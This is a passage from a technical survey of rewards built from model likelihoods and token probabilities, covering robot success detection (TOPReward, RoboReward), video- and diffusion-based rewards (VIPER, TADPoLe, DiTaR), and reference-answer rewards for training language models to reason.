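For success detection, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B, over 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. Robometer reached 0.930, and GVL 0.728. These are impressive figures for models with no reward training, but the score behind them isn't the raw log-probability of "True". It adds two quantities:

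1. The log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over the last three stretches of video, minus the same average over the first three.
2. The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" when a second prompt asks whether the whole video completed the instruction.

Chen and colleagues used the average and spread over all 279 attempts to put both scores on a common scale before adding them. This requires no success labels, but an engineer scoring a single new attempt would have to take the average and spread from earlier attempts.

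The successes in the test set appear to come from a collection of 150 demonstrations covering 22 tasks, and the failures from a separate collection covering 23, with only six tasks in common. If so, most of the comparisons behind the AUROC are between a success at one task and a failure at another, whereas training a policy requires successes to outscore failures at the same task.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways of scoring robots, including TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. When they used the highest final score to choose the most complete of several attempts at a task, TOPReward did worse than random choice.

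Liang and colleagues also collected failures that look like successes. In some, the robot makes the right movement but doesn't achieve the intended effect, such as sweeping a cloth across the table and leaving the stain. In others, it handles an object competently but doesn't follow the instruction, for example by putting the object in the wrong place. TOPReward gave half or more of these failures a score at least as high as that of the median completed attempt at the same task.

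The direction of the score was also a poor guide. TOPReward's score rose 56% of the time when an attempt moved forward and fell 50% of the time when it had a setback. Only 11% of the falls in the score corresponded to real setbacks. Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so a high VOC on them gives little idea of how a score will behave when something goes wrong.

Liang and colleagues' result probably differs from the AUROC of 0.965 for several reasons. They used TOPReward's basic score, compared attempts within each task, and used failures from policies that were attempting to complete the task. All three choices are closer to the conditions of policy training.

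Their results also weaken the case for using token probabilities instead of written judgements. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose commercial model that wrote down its progress estimates, chose the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. The difficulty with writing numbers may have been specific to the models Chen and colleagues used.

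### Sensitivity to the prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply. TOPReward leaves these markers out and has the model continue the prompt as ordinary text. When Chen and colleagues added the markers, the average VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B over three of their robot collections fell from 0.945 to 0.500. On recordings of a two-armed robot, it fell from 0.947 to 0.269. Molmo2-8B's score fell less, from 0.652 to 0.523.

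The videos, the instruction and the network were the same in both conditions, so the drop came entirely from formatting. The markers may make a conversational reply more likely, which would leave less probability for the bare word "True".

This restricts which models TOPReward can use. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro adds the markers automatically. With that model, TOPReward's VOC on Open X-Embodiment was 0.430, below the 0.572 from written percentages. Chen and colleagues think the markers may explain part of the gap.

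The choice of answer word matters too, and they advise checking both the prompt and the answer word for each new model. This check needs some recordings with known outcomes, but far less labelling than a training set would.

### Using the scores for imitation

Chen and colleagues also used TOPReward to train a real robot, though by imitation and not by trial and error. For each of six tasks they collected 50 demonstrations, some of them clumsy, and trained the policy to copy them. Each step counted according to how much the reward rose during it:

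weight = the smaller of exp(0.2 × rise in reward) and 2

A step gets a weight of 1.22 if the log-probability rises by 1 during it, and 0.82 if it falls by 1. The policy is therefore trained to copy every step to some degree, but with more weight on those that seem to advance the task.

The weighted policy beat plain copying on all six tasks. It averaged 6.8 successes in 10 trials, counting partial successes, compared with 4.8 for plain copying. Scores rose from 7 to 10 for both placing a doll in a box and picking up a cube, but only from 5.67 to 6.33 for putting a pen into a cup. Each task had only ten trials, but improvement on all six is unlikely to be luck.

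The experiment can't test whether the reward rejects the wrong behaviour, because every demonstration was an attempt at the right task. The reward only had to pick out the useful moments. The experiment also didn't compare these weights with ones that ignored the instruction, so the instruction's contribution is unknown.

Choosing which parts of the recordings to copy is harder when some attempts failed. Hu, Lu and colleagues recorded 4,096 simulated attempts at long household tasks, 1,892 of which failed. For each scoring method, they trained a policy to copy only the short stretches during which the score rose. The table gives the policies' success rates.

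| Stretches copied | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 44.2 |
| Those where TOPReward rose, Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.1 |
| Those where TOPReward rose, Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6 |
| All stretches from attempts labelled successful | 52.6 |
| Those where the ARS score rose | 57.9 |

TOPReward's selection was slightly worse than no selection with the smaller model and helped with the larger one, though less than a single success label per attempt would have. Hu, Lu and colleagues' method, ARS, also involves no reward training. It has Qwen3.6-27B write a timeline of events and inspect the frames again to verify each event before estimating progress.

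### False positives in written grades

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly how well vision-language models judge robots. Its benchmark has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Models are shown a recorded attempt and give a written grade from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete), so the results apply only indirectly to token probabilities.

Most existing robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made failures from them in two ways. First, they paired videos with new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions for each grade, including near misses, where the video fails only one minor requirement. Second, they cut videos short while keeping the original instructions.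 A person then checked every example in the benchmark.

The error is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Among the 20 models without Lee and colleagues' training, errors ranged from 0.691 for GPT-5 mini to 1.607 for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave TOPReward its best VOC, had an error of 0.892. After Lee and colleagues trained it on 45,072 examples made in a similar way, its error fell to 0.665, the lowest of all the models.

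An average error treats grades that are too high and too low alike, but a low grade slows a policy's learning, while a high one teaches it the wrong behaviour. Lee and colleagues give examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. When the task was to open a drawer, it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging in the gripper above the towel it should have been resting on. Asked to describe the video of the closed drawer, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, apparently because that is what usually happens.

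The mistakes reduced the gains when Lee and colleagues used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning on a real arm. For moving the monkey, the success rate rose from 5% to 75% with human rewards, 50% with their trained 8B model and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 90% with human rewards, 80% with the 8B model and 45% with Gemini.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found the same leaning towards success when they tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors did very well when the outcome was visible in how an object moved, but came close to guessing when the outcome depended on whether two parts had made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous,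 the models' reasoning tended to end in a verdict of success.

### Requiring a higher probability of "yes"

A token probability, unlike a written verdict, lets the user decide how confident the model must be. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this to filter simulated robot attempts before training a policy on them. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B whether each attempt had succeeded and checked its answers on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. When the model answered only yes or no, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures.

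The paper reports that accepting an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 cut the false positives substantially. Forty attempts are enough to show the problem but too few to measure it well. With 8 errors among 18 failures, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%.

A stricter threshold also rejects more successes, and the yes-or-no answers had already missed 7 of the 22. Guo and colleagues could accept this loss because they were generating 500 simulated attempts per task and needed only the successful ones. Adding the simulated attempts that passed the filter raised the policy's average success rate to 86.8%, from 75.2% with real successes alone. A robot learning by trial and error on hardware can discard far fewer attempts.

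A threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. If the model gives a near miss a higher probability of "yes" than a real success, any threshold low enough to accept the success will also accept the near miss. To improve the order, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on success labels from real attempts, because it wasn't accurate enough without them. Their filter is therefore a trained reward model that uses the probability of an answer token as its score.

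### Which failures are worth collecting

Lee and colleagues trained their 4B model with and without their artificial failures. Leaving them all out raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. But nearly all the benefit of the artificial failures was on test examples made by the same procedure. On RoboArena, the part of the benchmark that consists of naturally occurring attempts, the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without.

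Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of actual failures: an operator guiding the robot arm through a mistake, a policy failing on its own, a person failing by hand on camera, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. They used each source to fine-tune Robometer on five tasks, then used the resulting rewards, combined with a human success label, for reinforcement learning on three of them. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and 60% to 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. The operator-guided failures took the most effort to collect and gave the highest average success, but the low-effort sources came close.

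More data didn't always help. Fine-tuning Robometer on ten policy failures per task helped about as much as using five operator-guided ones, but using twenty made it worse than no fine-tuning. Simulated failures also became harmful at 25 to 30 per task. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so the extra training may have caused the harm, rather than the extra examples.

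They also gave the failures to a frozen model, GPT-4o, as examples in its prompt, and had it write percentages in the GVL style. Its accuracy barely changed, whichever source the failures came from. If the same holds for answer-token rewards, showing a frozen model a few failures won't replace training.

The two studies differ on how well tests on recordings predict the results of training. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found correlations of only 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting successes, over 15 combinations of reward and task, and neither was statistically significant. This may be because Lee and colleagues tested reward models with a wider range of quality, including an untrained model and early versions of their trained ones, which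 makes good and bad rewards easier to tell apart. Tests on recordings did identify the worst reward in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' study. On a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, and training on it lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%.

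## Training agents on image and video likelihoods

VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards) established the use of video likelihoods as rewards. Escontrela and colleagues trained policies on 28 tasks without using the tasks' own rewards. Fifteen tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite, where simulated bodies learn to balance or walk. Seven were Atari games, and six required a simulated robot arm to handle objects.

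They first collected videos of experts. For the control tasks and the games, the experts were other policies, trained on the true rewards until they stopped improving. Out of 1,000 recorded episodes per task, the researchers kept the best 50 for the control tasks and the best 100 for the games. For the robot arm, a planning program with full knowledge of the scene supplied 100 demonstrations per task. They then trained video models on these clips, froze them, and gave each policy the reward

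log p(next frame | preceding frames, task label) + β × exploration bonus

On the control tasks, the policies came close to the experts, although they received only camera images and the experts received exact positions and speeds. On the games, they came close to policies trained on the real score. On the robot tasks, they did better than policies trained on the true reward. That reward arrives only after a long series of correct actions, so a policy rarely finds it by trial and error, whereas the video model scores every step.

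In VIPER, the instruction was a task label. The model learned what each label meant only from the expert videos tagged with it, so users could not request a behaviour that no expert had demonstrated.

However, the method could transfer a known task to a different robot. Escontrela and colleagues trained a video model on 30 tasks performed by one type of robot arm and 23 performed by another, with 20 tasks in common. They then chose a saucepan task that was absent from the first arm's training videos. The model gave expert videos of the first arm performing this task a higher likelihood than videos of random movement, and a policy trained on the model's likelihoods learned the task.

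Before training, Escontrela and colleagues checked their reward against the true reward by scoring expert and random behaviour. The experts scored higher, but random movement is about the easiest failure to detect, and the check included no near misses. The trained policies are better evidence, because a policy passes through many half-right behaviours on its way to expert level, and the reward didn't leave it stuck in any of them. But the expert videos for each label showed only the right behaviour, and a task such as walking has no close counterpart to opening the wrong drawer.

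### Failures and fixes

The stationary robot arm from earlier sections was one of several failures during VIPER's development. The arm's controller runs at a high rate and the demonstrations start slowly, so adjacent frames were almost identical. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward. The arm in an expert demonstration moves visibly over that longer interval, which makes a motionless clip less probable. The right interval depends on the robot's speed. The control tasks and games needed no frame skipping.

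In the Atari game Pong, the experts never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every video used to train the model. Once the opponent scored against a policy in training, every later frame showed an opponent's score that was absent from those videos, and the policy began to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard in the training videos made play more stable. The likelihood depends on the whole image, so someone has to identify which parts are irrelevant to the behaviour.

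Setting β to zero removed the exploration bonus and made the policies' behaviour collapse, as the theory of likelihood maximisation predicts. Performance improved as β rose, and weighting the bonus and the likelihood equally worked well.

Compression caused another problem because the model scores the discrete codes that represent a frame, not the frame itself. With too few codes, small objects disappear. In the game Breakout the ball disappeared, so no policy could learn to hit it from the reward. Using more codes per frame brings the ball back but takes more compute per frame, which leaves room for fewer preceding frames. With too little history, the reward becomes short-sighted, and with none, Escontrela and colleagues expect many policies to stand still.

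They also warn that the reward can favour predictable states when the environment has some randomness or the demonstrators are inconsistent. If a policy acts correctly in a situation with ten equally likely next frames, the log-probability of whichever frame follows is about −2.3. If only one next frame is possible, the log-probability is 0. The policy can therefore gain reward by avoiding uncertain situations, even when the task leads through them.

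Replacing the video model with one of similar size that predicts many codes of a frame in parallel gave much worse policies, possibly because its likelihoods were noisier. Another replacement predicted a summary of future frames instead of a probability, and policies trained with it often settled into a fixed pose that scored well.

### A sentence and a frozen image generator

*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, or TADPoLe, does take a sentence, and it needs no expert videos. Luo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers had trained on captioned pictures from the internet, and left it unchanged. After each action, a program renders the scene, adds random noise to the picture, and has the network predict that noise twice, once with the sentence and once without. Two quantities follow:

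alignment = |prediction with text − prediction without text|²

reconstruction = |prediction without text − true noise|² − |prediction with text − true noise|²

The reward is

symlog(2,000 × alignment) + symlog(200 × reconstruction)

where symlog(x) is the logarithm of 1 + |x|, with the sign of x.

The reconstruction term is the noisy sample of the log-likelihood ratio from the first section. For single images, TADPoLe draws one sample at each step, at a noise level between 400 and 500 out of 1,000.

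The alignment term isn't a likelihood or a ratio of likelihoods. Expanding the squares shows how the two terms are related:

reconstruction = alignment + 2 × (prediction without text − prediction with text) · (prediction with text − true noise)

where the dot multiplies the two differences pixel by pixel and adds up the results. For an ideal network and pictures that really come from the distribution the sentence describes, the last part averages to zero and the two terms agree. For pictures typical of the network without any sentence, the same algebra gives an average reconstruction of minus the alignment. A large alignment term therefore shows that the sentence changes the prediction a great deal, but it can accompany evidence for the sentence or against it.

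Luo and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect the term to work anyway. If the network detects something in the noisy picture that fits the sentence, its prediction should move further towards what the sentence describes. In their examples, matching picture-sentence pairs scored higher than mismatched ones at medium noise levels, where the diffusion classifier also works best.

They found the alignment term crucial in training. The table shows how a simulated humanoid performed with different weights on the two terms, measured by the environment's own reward for standing or walking.

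| Weight on alignment | Weight on reconstruction | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |

The humanoid barely walked when the reconstruction term dominated, so the term closest to a log-likelihood ratio was the less useful of the two. These figures are rough, since the humanoid averaged only 145.6 for walking with the best weights over the five runs of the main experiment. The table also has no results for either term alone.

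The symlog step mattered almost as much. Without it, the average for walking fell from 226.3 to 4.6, while the average for standing fell only from 267.2 to 239.7. Symlog compresses each term's large values without changing their order, so a test based only on how each term ranks pictures could not have distinguished the reward that taught walking from the one that didn't.

Luo and colleagues chose the weights by looking at the environment's rewards for standing and walking, then reused those weights for every other task. The method therefore relied on some outside information about success, though far less than designing a reward for each task would require.

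### Diffusion rewards against CLIP rewards

Luo and colleagues mainly compared their method with the CLIP similarity reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, using a CLIP model about the same size as Stable Diffusion. A single picture can't show speed and often can't show direction, so for walking they switched to AnimateDiff, a text-to-video generator, and scored short windows of frames. They compared this with ViCLIP, a version of CLIP for video. The table gives the environment's own measure of performance, and the last column shows a policy trained directly on that measure.

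| Prompt | Diffusion reward | CLIP or ViCLIP reward | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person standing" | 254.4 | 247.1 | 287.7 |
| "a person walking" | 145.6 | 25.5 | 275.1 |
| "a dog walking" | 60.2 | 14.7 | 280.1 |

The two kinds of reward worked about equally well for standing. For walking, agents trained on the diffusion reward scored much higher, but they still reached only about half the attainable score for the humanoid and a fifth for the dog. With ViCLIP, the humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture, and the dog moved into a pose and stayed there.

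The environments have no reward function for kneeling or doing the splits, so 25 people watched one video per policy and judged whether it matched its prompt. For kneeling, 64% said the diffusion-trained policy matched, compared with 48% for the CLIP-trained one. The figures were 60% and 52% for the lotus position, 84% and 64% for the splits, and 84% and 16% for a standing dog. The gap is large only for the dog; for kneeling, it amounts to four people. For the splits, a CLIP-based model adapted to robot videos did slightly better than either, at 88%.

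Luo and colleagues also varied small details of the prompt. They trained one humanoid to stand, another to stand with its hands above its head and a third to stand with its hands on its hips, and the final poses differed accordingly. The third humanoid first learned to stand, after 1.5 million steps, and had its hands on its hips by the end of training at 2 million. This is encouraging because standing with the arms anywhere else would nearly satisfy that prompt. However, the poses were judged by eye, and scoring each one under the other two prompts would have made the evidence stronger.

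Training may work less well with other prompts. Luo and colleagues note that nobody can control how much each word contributes to the reward, and that a policy might stay still because its image already matches the noun. For example, an image of a dog lying on the ground already matches much of the prompt "a dog chasing its tail".

### Adding the reward to a success signal

Luo and colleagues then tried robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They added a sparse success signal, a reward that the environment gives only when the task is complete. Over ten tasks, the average success rate was 50.6% with the TADPoLe reward and 25.0% with the CLIP reward.

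In the paper's appendix, policies trained on the success signal alone succeeded 60.7% of the time, averaged over the same ten tasks. The table shows the average success rate and the rates for four of the tasks, in percent.

| Reward | Ten tasks | Open door | Close window | Open window | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 60.7 | 0 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 12.7 |
| With TADPoLe reward | 50.6 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 |
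| With CLIP reward | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Both rewards did harm on average, and the CLIP reward did much more harm than TADPoLe. TADPoLe helped most on opening the door, where policies with only the success signal never succeeded, because a reward at every step can lead the arm to the handle. The spread of TADPoLe's results on this task over ten runs matches what four perfect runs and six complete failures would produce. On closing the window, most policies could find the solution unaided, and the extra reward pulled them away from it. This may be partly because the reward came from single frames, and one frame of a half-open window doesn't show which way it is moving.

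### Adapting the generator to the scene

In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng et al., 2025), the same group later tested whether a general video generator gives better rewards after being adapted using some footage of the simulator. They collected 25 expert videos for each of seven Meta-World tasks and tried several ways of combining them with AnimateDiff. They then trained policies on nine tasks, seven of which were not in the videos.

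The table gives the policies' average success rate. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the model's generated videos of unseen tasks are from real ones (lower is better).

| Video model used for the reward | Success (%) | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, unchanged | 39.8 | 4,470 |
| Small model trained only on the expert videos | 30.2 | 3,081 |
| AnimateDiff, fine-tuned on the expert videos | 31.0 | 915 |
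| AnimateDiff, adapted with still pictures | 44.0 | 2,316 |
| Small model, guided by AnimateDiff | 40.2 | 1,238 |
| AnimateDiff, guided by the small model | 68.3 | 1,250 |

The best method keeps AnimateDiff frozen and adds a fraction of the small model's noise prediction to AnimateDiff's. AnimateDiff supplies the knowledge of language, and the small model supplies the look and movement of the simulator. The gain doesn't depend on one network, since the method raised success from 37.5% to 65.2% when a different general model replaced AnimateDiff.

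The fine-tuned model produced by far the most realistic videos but gave worse rewards than the unchanged model. Realism is evidently a poor guide to whether a generator will provide good rewards, which fits the disappointing scores of newer image generators on matched pairs.

The ranking changed again for walking. The combination that did best on the robot arm lowered the humanoid's score from 145.8 to 92.6, though it raised the dog's from 60.2 to 88.7. Adapting the model with 20 still pictures gave the best scores for both, 174.7 for the humanoid and 117.9 for the dog.

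To choose the noise level and other settings for walking, Luo, Zeng and colleagues took one expert video and one poor video from each environment and looked for settings that gave the expert video the higher reward. This saved many training runs, but it didn't identify which models would work. With settings chosen this way, the humanoid scored 2.4 with the small model alone and 1.8 with the small model guided by AnimateDiff.

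### Retests of the raw likelihood

VIPER's success on 28 tasks has been hard to repeat on other robot benchmarks. In *TeViR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained VIPER on eight Meta-World tasks without any reward from the environment, and it failed on most of them within 2 million steps. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added VIPER's likelihood to the environment's reward. Their table gives final success rates, in percent, for twelve Meta-World tasks and four tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill.

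| Reward added to the environment's own | Meta-World | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

Adding VIPER's reward, like adding TADPoLe's, produced worse policies than leaving it out, even though VIPER's video model had trained on expert videos of the same tasks. Both retests come from papers that propose a rival reward, so their authors had less reason than VIPER's inventors to tune VIPER carefully. The retests also used a different learning algorithm from the one that produced VIPER's own robot results. Still, the two results are consistent, and the gap on ManiSkill is more than 30 points.

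Diffusion Reward (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is closely related to VIPER. It rewards a policy for reaching situations where a video model trained on experts predicts nearly the same next frame each time. This makes predictability the explicit goal, and the results suggest that the pull towards predictable states is real. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Diffusion Reward scored 28 on a walking task, against 640 with the environment's own reward. On a task where a one-legged robot only has to stand, Diffusion Reward scored 776 and the environment's reward 646. In a task that required picking up a puck, the arm grasped the puck and then carried it away from the target.

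Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a likelihood measures how well the present moment fits what experts do, not whether things are getting better or worse. *No Free Checker*, a 2026 survey of methods for checking robot policies, makes the related point that, under unfamiliar conditions, behaviour with a high likelihood need not be correct.

Their alternative, DiTaR, still starts from a prediction error, but it rewards the change in that error:

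reward = exp(−error now) − exp(−error a moment ago)

If the arm stays still in a predictable position, the two parts are equal and the reward is zero. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values largely cancel, so the total depends mainly on how the attempt starts and ends. A raw likelihood instead rewards the policy at every step for remaining somewhere predictable. DiTaR also takes a sentence as the instruction, and it computes the error on a compressed representation designed to leave out lighting, background and camera movement. The comparison in the table can't separate the effect of that representation from the effect of rewarding change.

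### Comparing behaviour with a generated video

Several recent methods use the generator to produce an example of the task and then measure how closely the policy follows it. TeViR uses the first camera image and a sentence describing the task to generate eight frames of the task being done, then rewards the policy for matching them. One part of the reward is the similarity between the current image and the closest generated frame. Another part grows as the policy reaches later frames in order, so a policy learning to open a door can't skip the handle and go straight to the open door. Neither part measures a probability, but together they reward progress through the task, which a likelihood doesn't.

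Chen, Li and colleagues trained the generator on 30 expert videos per task from each of three cameras, and set each camera's weight separately for each simulated task. TeViR then did well on the eight tasks where VIPER mostly failed. On a real robot arm, policies trained with both TeViR and a success signal put a carrot on a plate and opened a sliding compartment 100% of the time. Policies trained with the success signal alone succeeded 65% and 90% of the time, respectively.

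Errors in generated videos harm TeViR less than a method that copies the videos directly by working out the action between each pair of frames. When Chen, Li and colleagues replaced one frame in eight with a wrong or misplaced one, TeViR's success rate fell from 100% to 86.7% at pressing a handle and from 96.7% to 56.7% at closing a window. The copying method's success rates fell to 40% and 10%. TeViR's policy learns by trial and error, so it can recover from a misleading frame. With two frames in eight wrong, however, its success rates were only 26.7% and 33.3%.

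Wang, Wu and colleagues use a much larger generator, CogVideoX, which they fine-tuned on videos of real robots. They supplement the environment's detailed reward with the similarity to a generated video and a measure of how likely each action is to lead to the goal image. On a task that requires placing an object on a shelf, the total score rose from 154 to 814. In the same experiments, TADPoLe did worse than the other methods on five of the harder Meta-World tasks, and on one of them its policy never touched the object.

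*Dream2Reward* most directly compares a likelihood-type score with this kind of matching, because both come from the same trained network. Given an instruction and the last few frames, the network predicts how the scene should change over the next half second in a successful attempt. The reward compares the direction and size of the predicted change with those of the actual change. As a control, *Dream2Reward* scores the same recordings by the network's denoising error, which stands in for the likelihood.

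On 400 recordings of a real robot, comparing the changes gave an AUROC of 0.95, and the denoising error gave 0.458. Within each task, the AUROC of the denoising error averaged 0.273, so a failed attempt usually scored higher than a successful one. The successes were mostly human demonstrations and the failures all came from a trained policy, so differences in style of movement may have made them easier to tell apart. That can't explain why one score was usually higher for successes and the other for failures, when both came from the same network and the same recordings. Leaving out the instruction lowered the AUROC of the better score only to 0.80, so much of its success came from detecting movement that would look wrong whatever the robot had been told to do.

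## Training language models on the probability of a reference answer

Developers usually teach a language model to reason in writing by rewarding it only for correct answers. A program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match. This works for numbers and short expressions, but no simple program can tell whether two proofs are equivalent. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that an automatic checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers in one large collection of maths problems.

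A reference-answer reward needs no checker:

1. The model receives a question and writes its reasoning, stopping where its answer would begin.
2. The training program inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. The model processes the whole text once, which gives a probability for each token of the reference answer.
4. The program combines these probabilities into a reward, and training makes the reasoning more likely if it scored above other attempts at the same question.

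A tokenizer can split the characters at the end of the reasoning differently depending on the answer that follows. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoids this by ending the reasoning one character early. Training was unstable without this adjustment.

### The policy scores itself

The scorer is usually the policy being trained, so the reward can rise either because the model writes better reasoning or because it gets better at predicting the reference answer after any reasoning. The full training update reinforces high-scoring reasoning and also applies ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer.

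The second part, which fine-tunes the model on the reference answer, can train it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. In an example from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, a model reasons its way to 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. If the reward is the log-probability, the fine-tuning part has the same weight after every piece of reasoning, so it trains the model to write 6 after an argument for 7. If the reward is the plain probability, that part is weighted by the probability of "6", which is small after such an argument. The paper offers this as a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues found, consistent with it, that their method worked best on short maths answers when the fine-tuning part had a hundredth of its normal weight or less. They suspect that a larger weight makes the model memorise answers.

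Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, handle the moving scorer differently. They train on ordinary text, where the "reference answer" is simply the next token, and the model writes a short thought before predicting it:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

The baseline p̄ is a slowly updated average of the model's past weights. A frozen baseline would fall too far behind the model, while using the model itself as the baseline would push the difference towards zero, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues say can lead to degenerate strategies. They also apply the update only to the tokens of the thought, which removes the direct fine-tuning on answers.

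The method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while continued pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. After identical further training, the model trained with the method scored 42.5 and the other scored 39.9. The benchmarks are independent of the reward, so the thoughts that made text more predictable also helped the model answer questions.

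### Turning token probabilities into a reward

Write q for the question, z for the reasoning and a for a reference answer of n tokens. The main variants are as follows.

| Reward | Formula | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p(a \| q, z) | Equals the expected exact-match reward |
| Mean token probability (*RLPR*) | (1/n) × sum of p(token \| q, z, earlier answer tokens) | One unlikely token can't ruin the score |
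| Log-probability | log p(a \| q, z) | Still varies when the probability is tiny |
| Group estimate (JEPO) | log of the average of p(a \| q, z) over several attempts | Closer to the model's overall chance of giving the answer |

The probability reward is less noisy than the right-or-wrong reward it replaces. If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly after some reasoning, a sampled answer earns 1 or 0 at random, whereas the probability reward for that reasoning is always 0.3. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* proves that using the probability reward instead never increases the variance of the training update.

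The advantage disappears when answers are long. In the proof experiments described below, one model gave reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token before training and −1.11 after the best training. A 200-token proof with a log-probability of exactly −1.11 at every token would have a total log-probability of −222.

| Reward | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10^-112 | 10^-97 | 10^-97 |
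| Mean token probability | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability | −257 | −222 | 35 |

The probability has grown by a factor of about 10^15, but the reward is still practically zero. A computer using the usual 32-bit number format would round both the old and new values to zero. With a two-token answer, the same improvement would raise the probability from 0.08 to 0.11, which is enough to learn from. VeriFree's training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens.

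The group estimate in JEPO, Tang and colleagues' method, addresses a different problem, which is how much to penalise failed attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.5 after one of them and 0.001 after each of the others. The plain log-probability reward puts each weak attempt 2.1 points below the average of the other three. JEPO rewards each attempt by how much it changes the group's score, so a weak attempt loses only 0.3 points, because the group already has a good chance of producing the answer and one more failure barely changes that.

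### Short answers: equal accuracy, different habits

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared all these rewards on two chat models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short maths answers. The other two, NuminaProof and Alpaca, have long answers that a program can't check. NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with model responses.

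The table shows the results for Llama on MATH. "Most likely" means that the model picked its most probable token at each step, and "sampled" means that it drew tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average token probability of one half.

| Training | Most likely answer correct (%) | Sampled answer correct (%) | Perplexity |
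|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

All the rewards based on a reference answer match or slightly beat the right-or-wrong reward when the model gives its most likely answer. When the model samples, accuracy is about 7 percentage points lower with the log-probability reward than with the right-or-wrong reward. The gap is larger on DeepScaleR, where Llama's sampled accuracy was 18.0% with log-probability and 28.5% with the right-or-wrong reward. Even there, Llama's most likely answers were correct more often with log-probability (32.4% against 28.6%).

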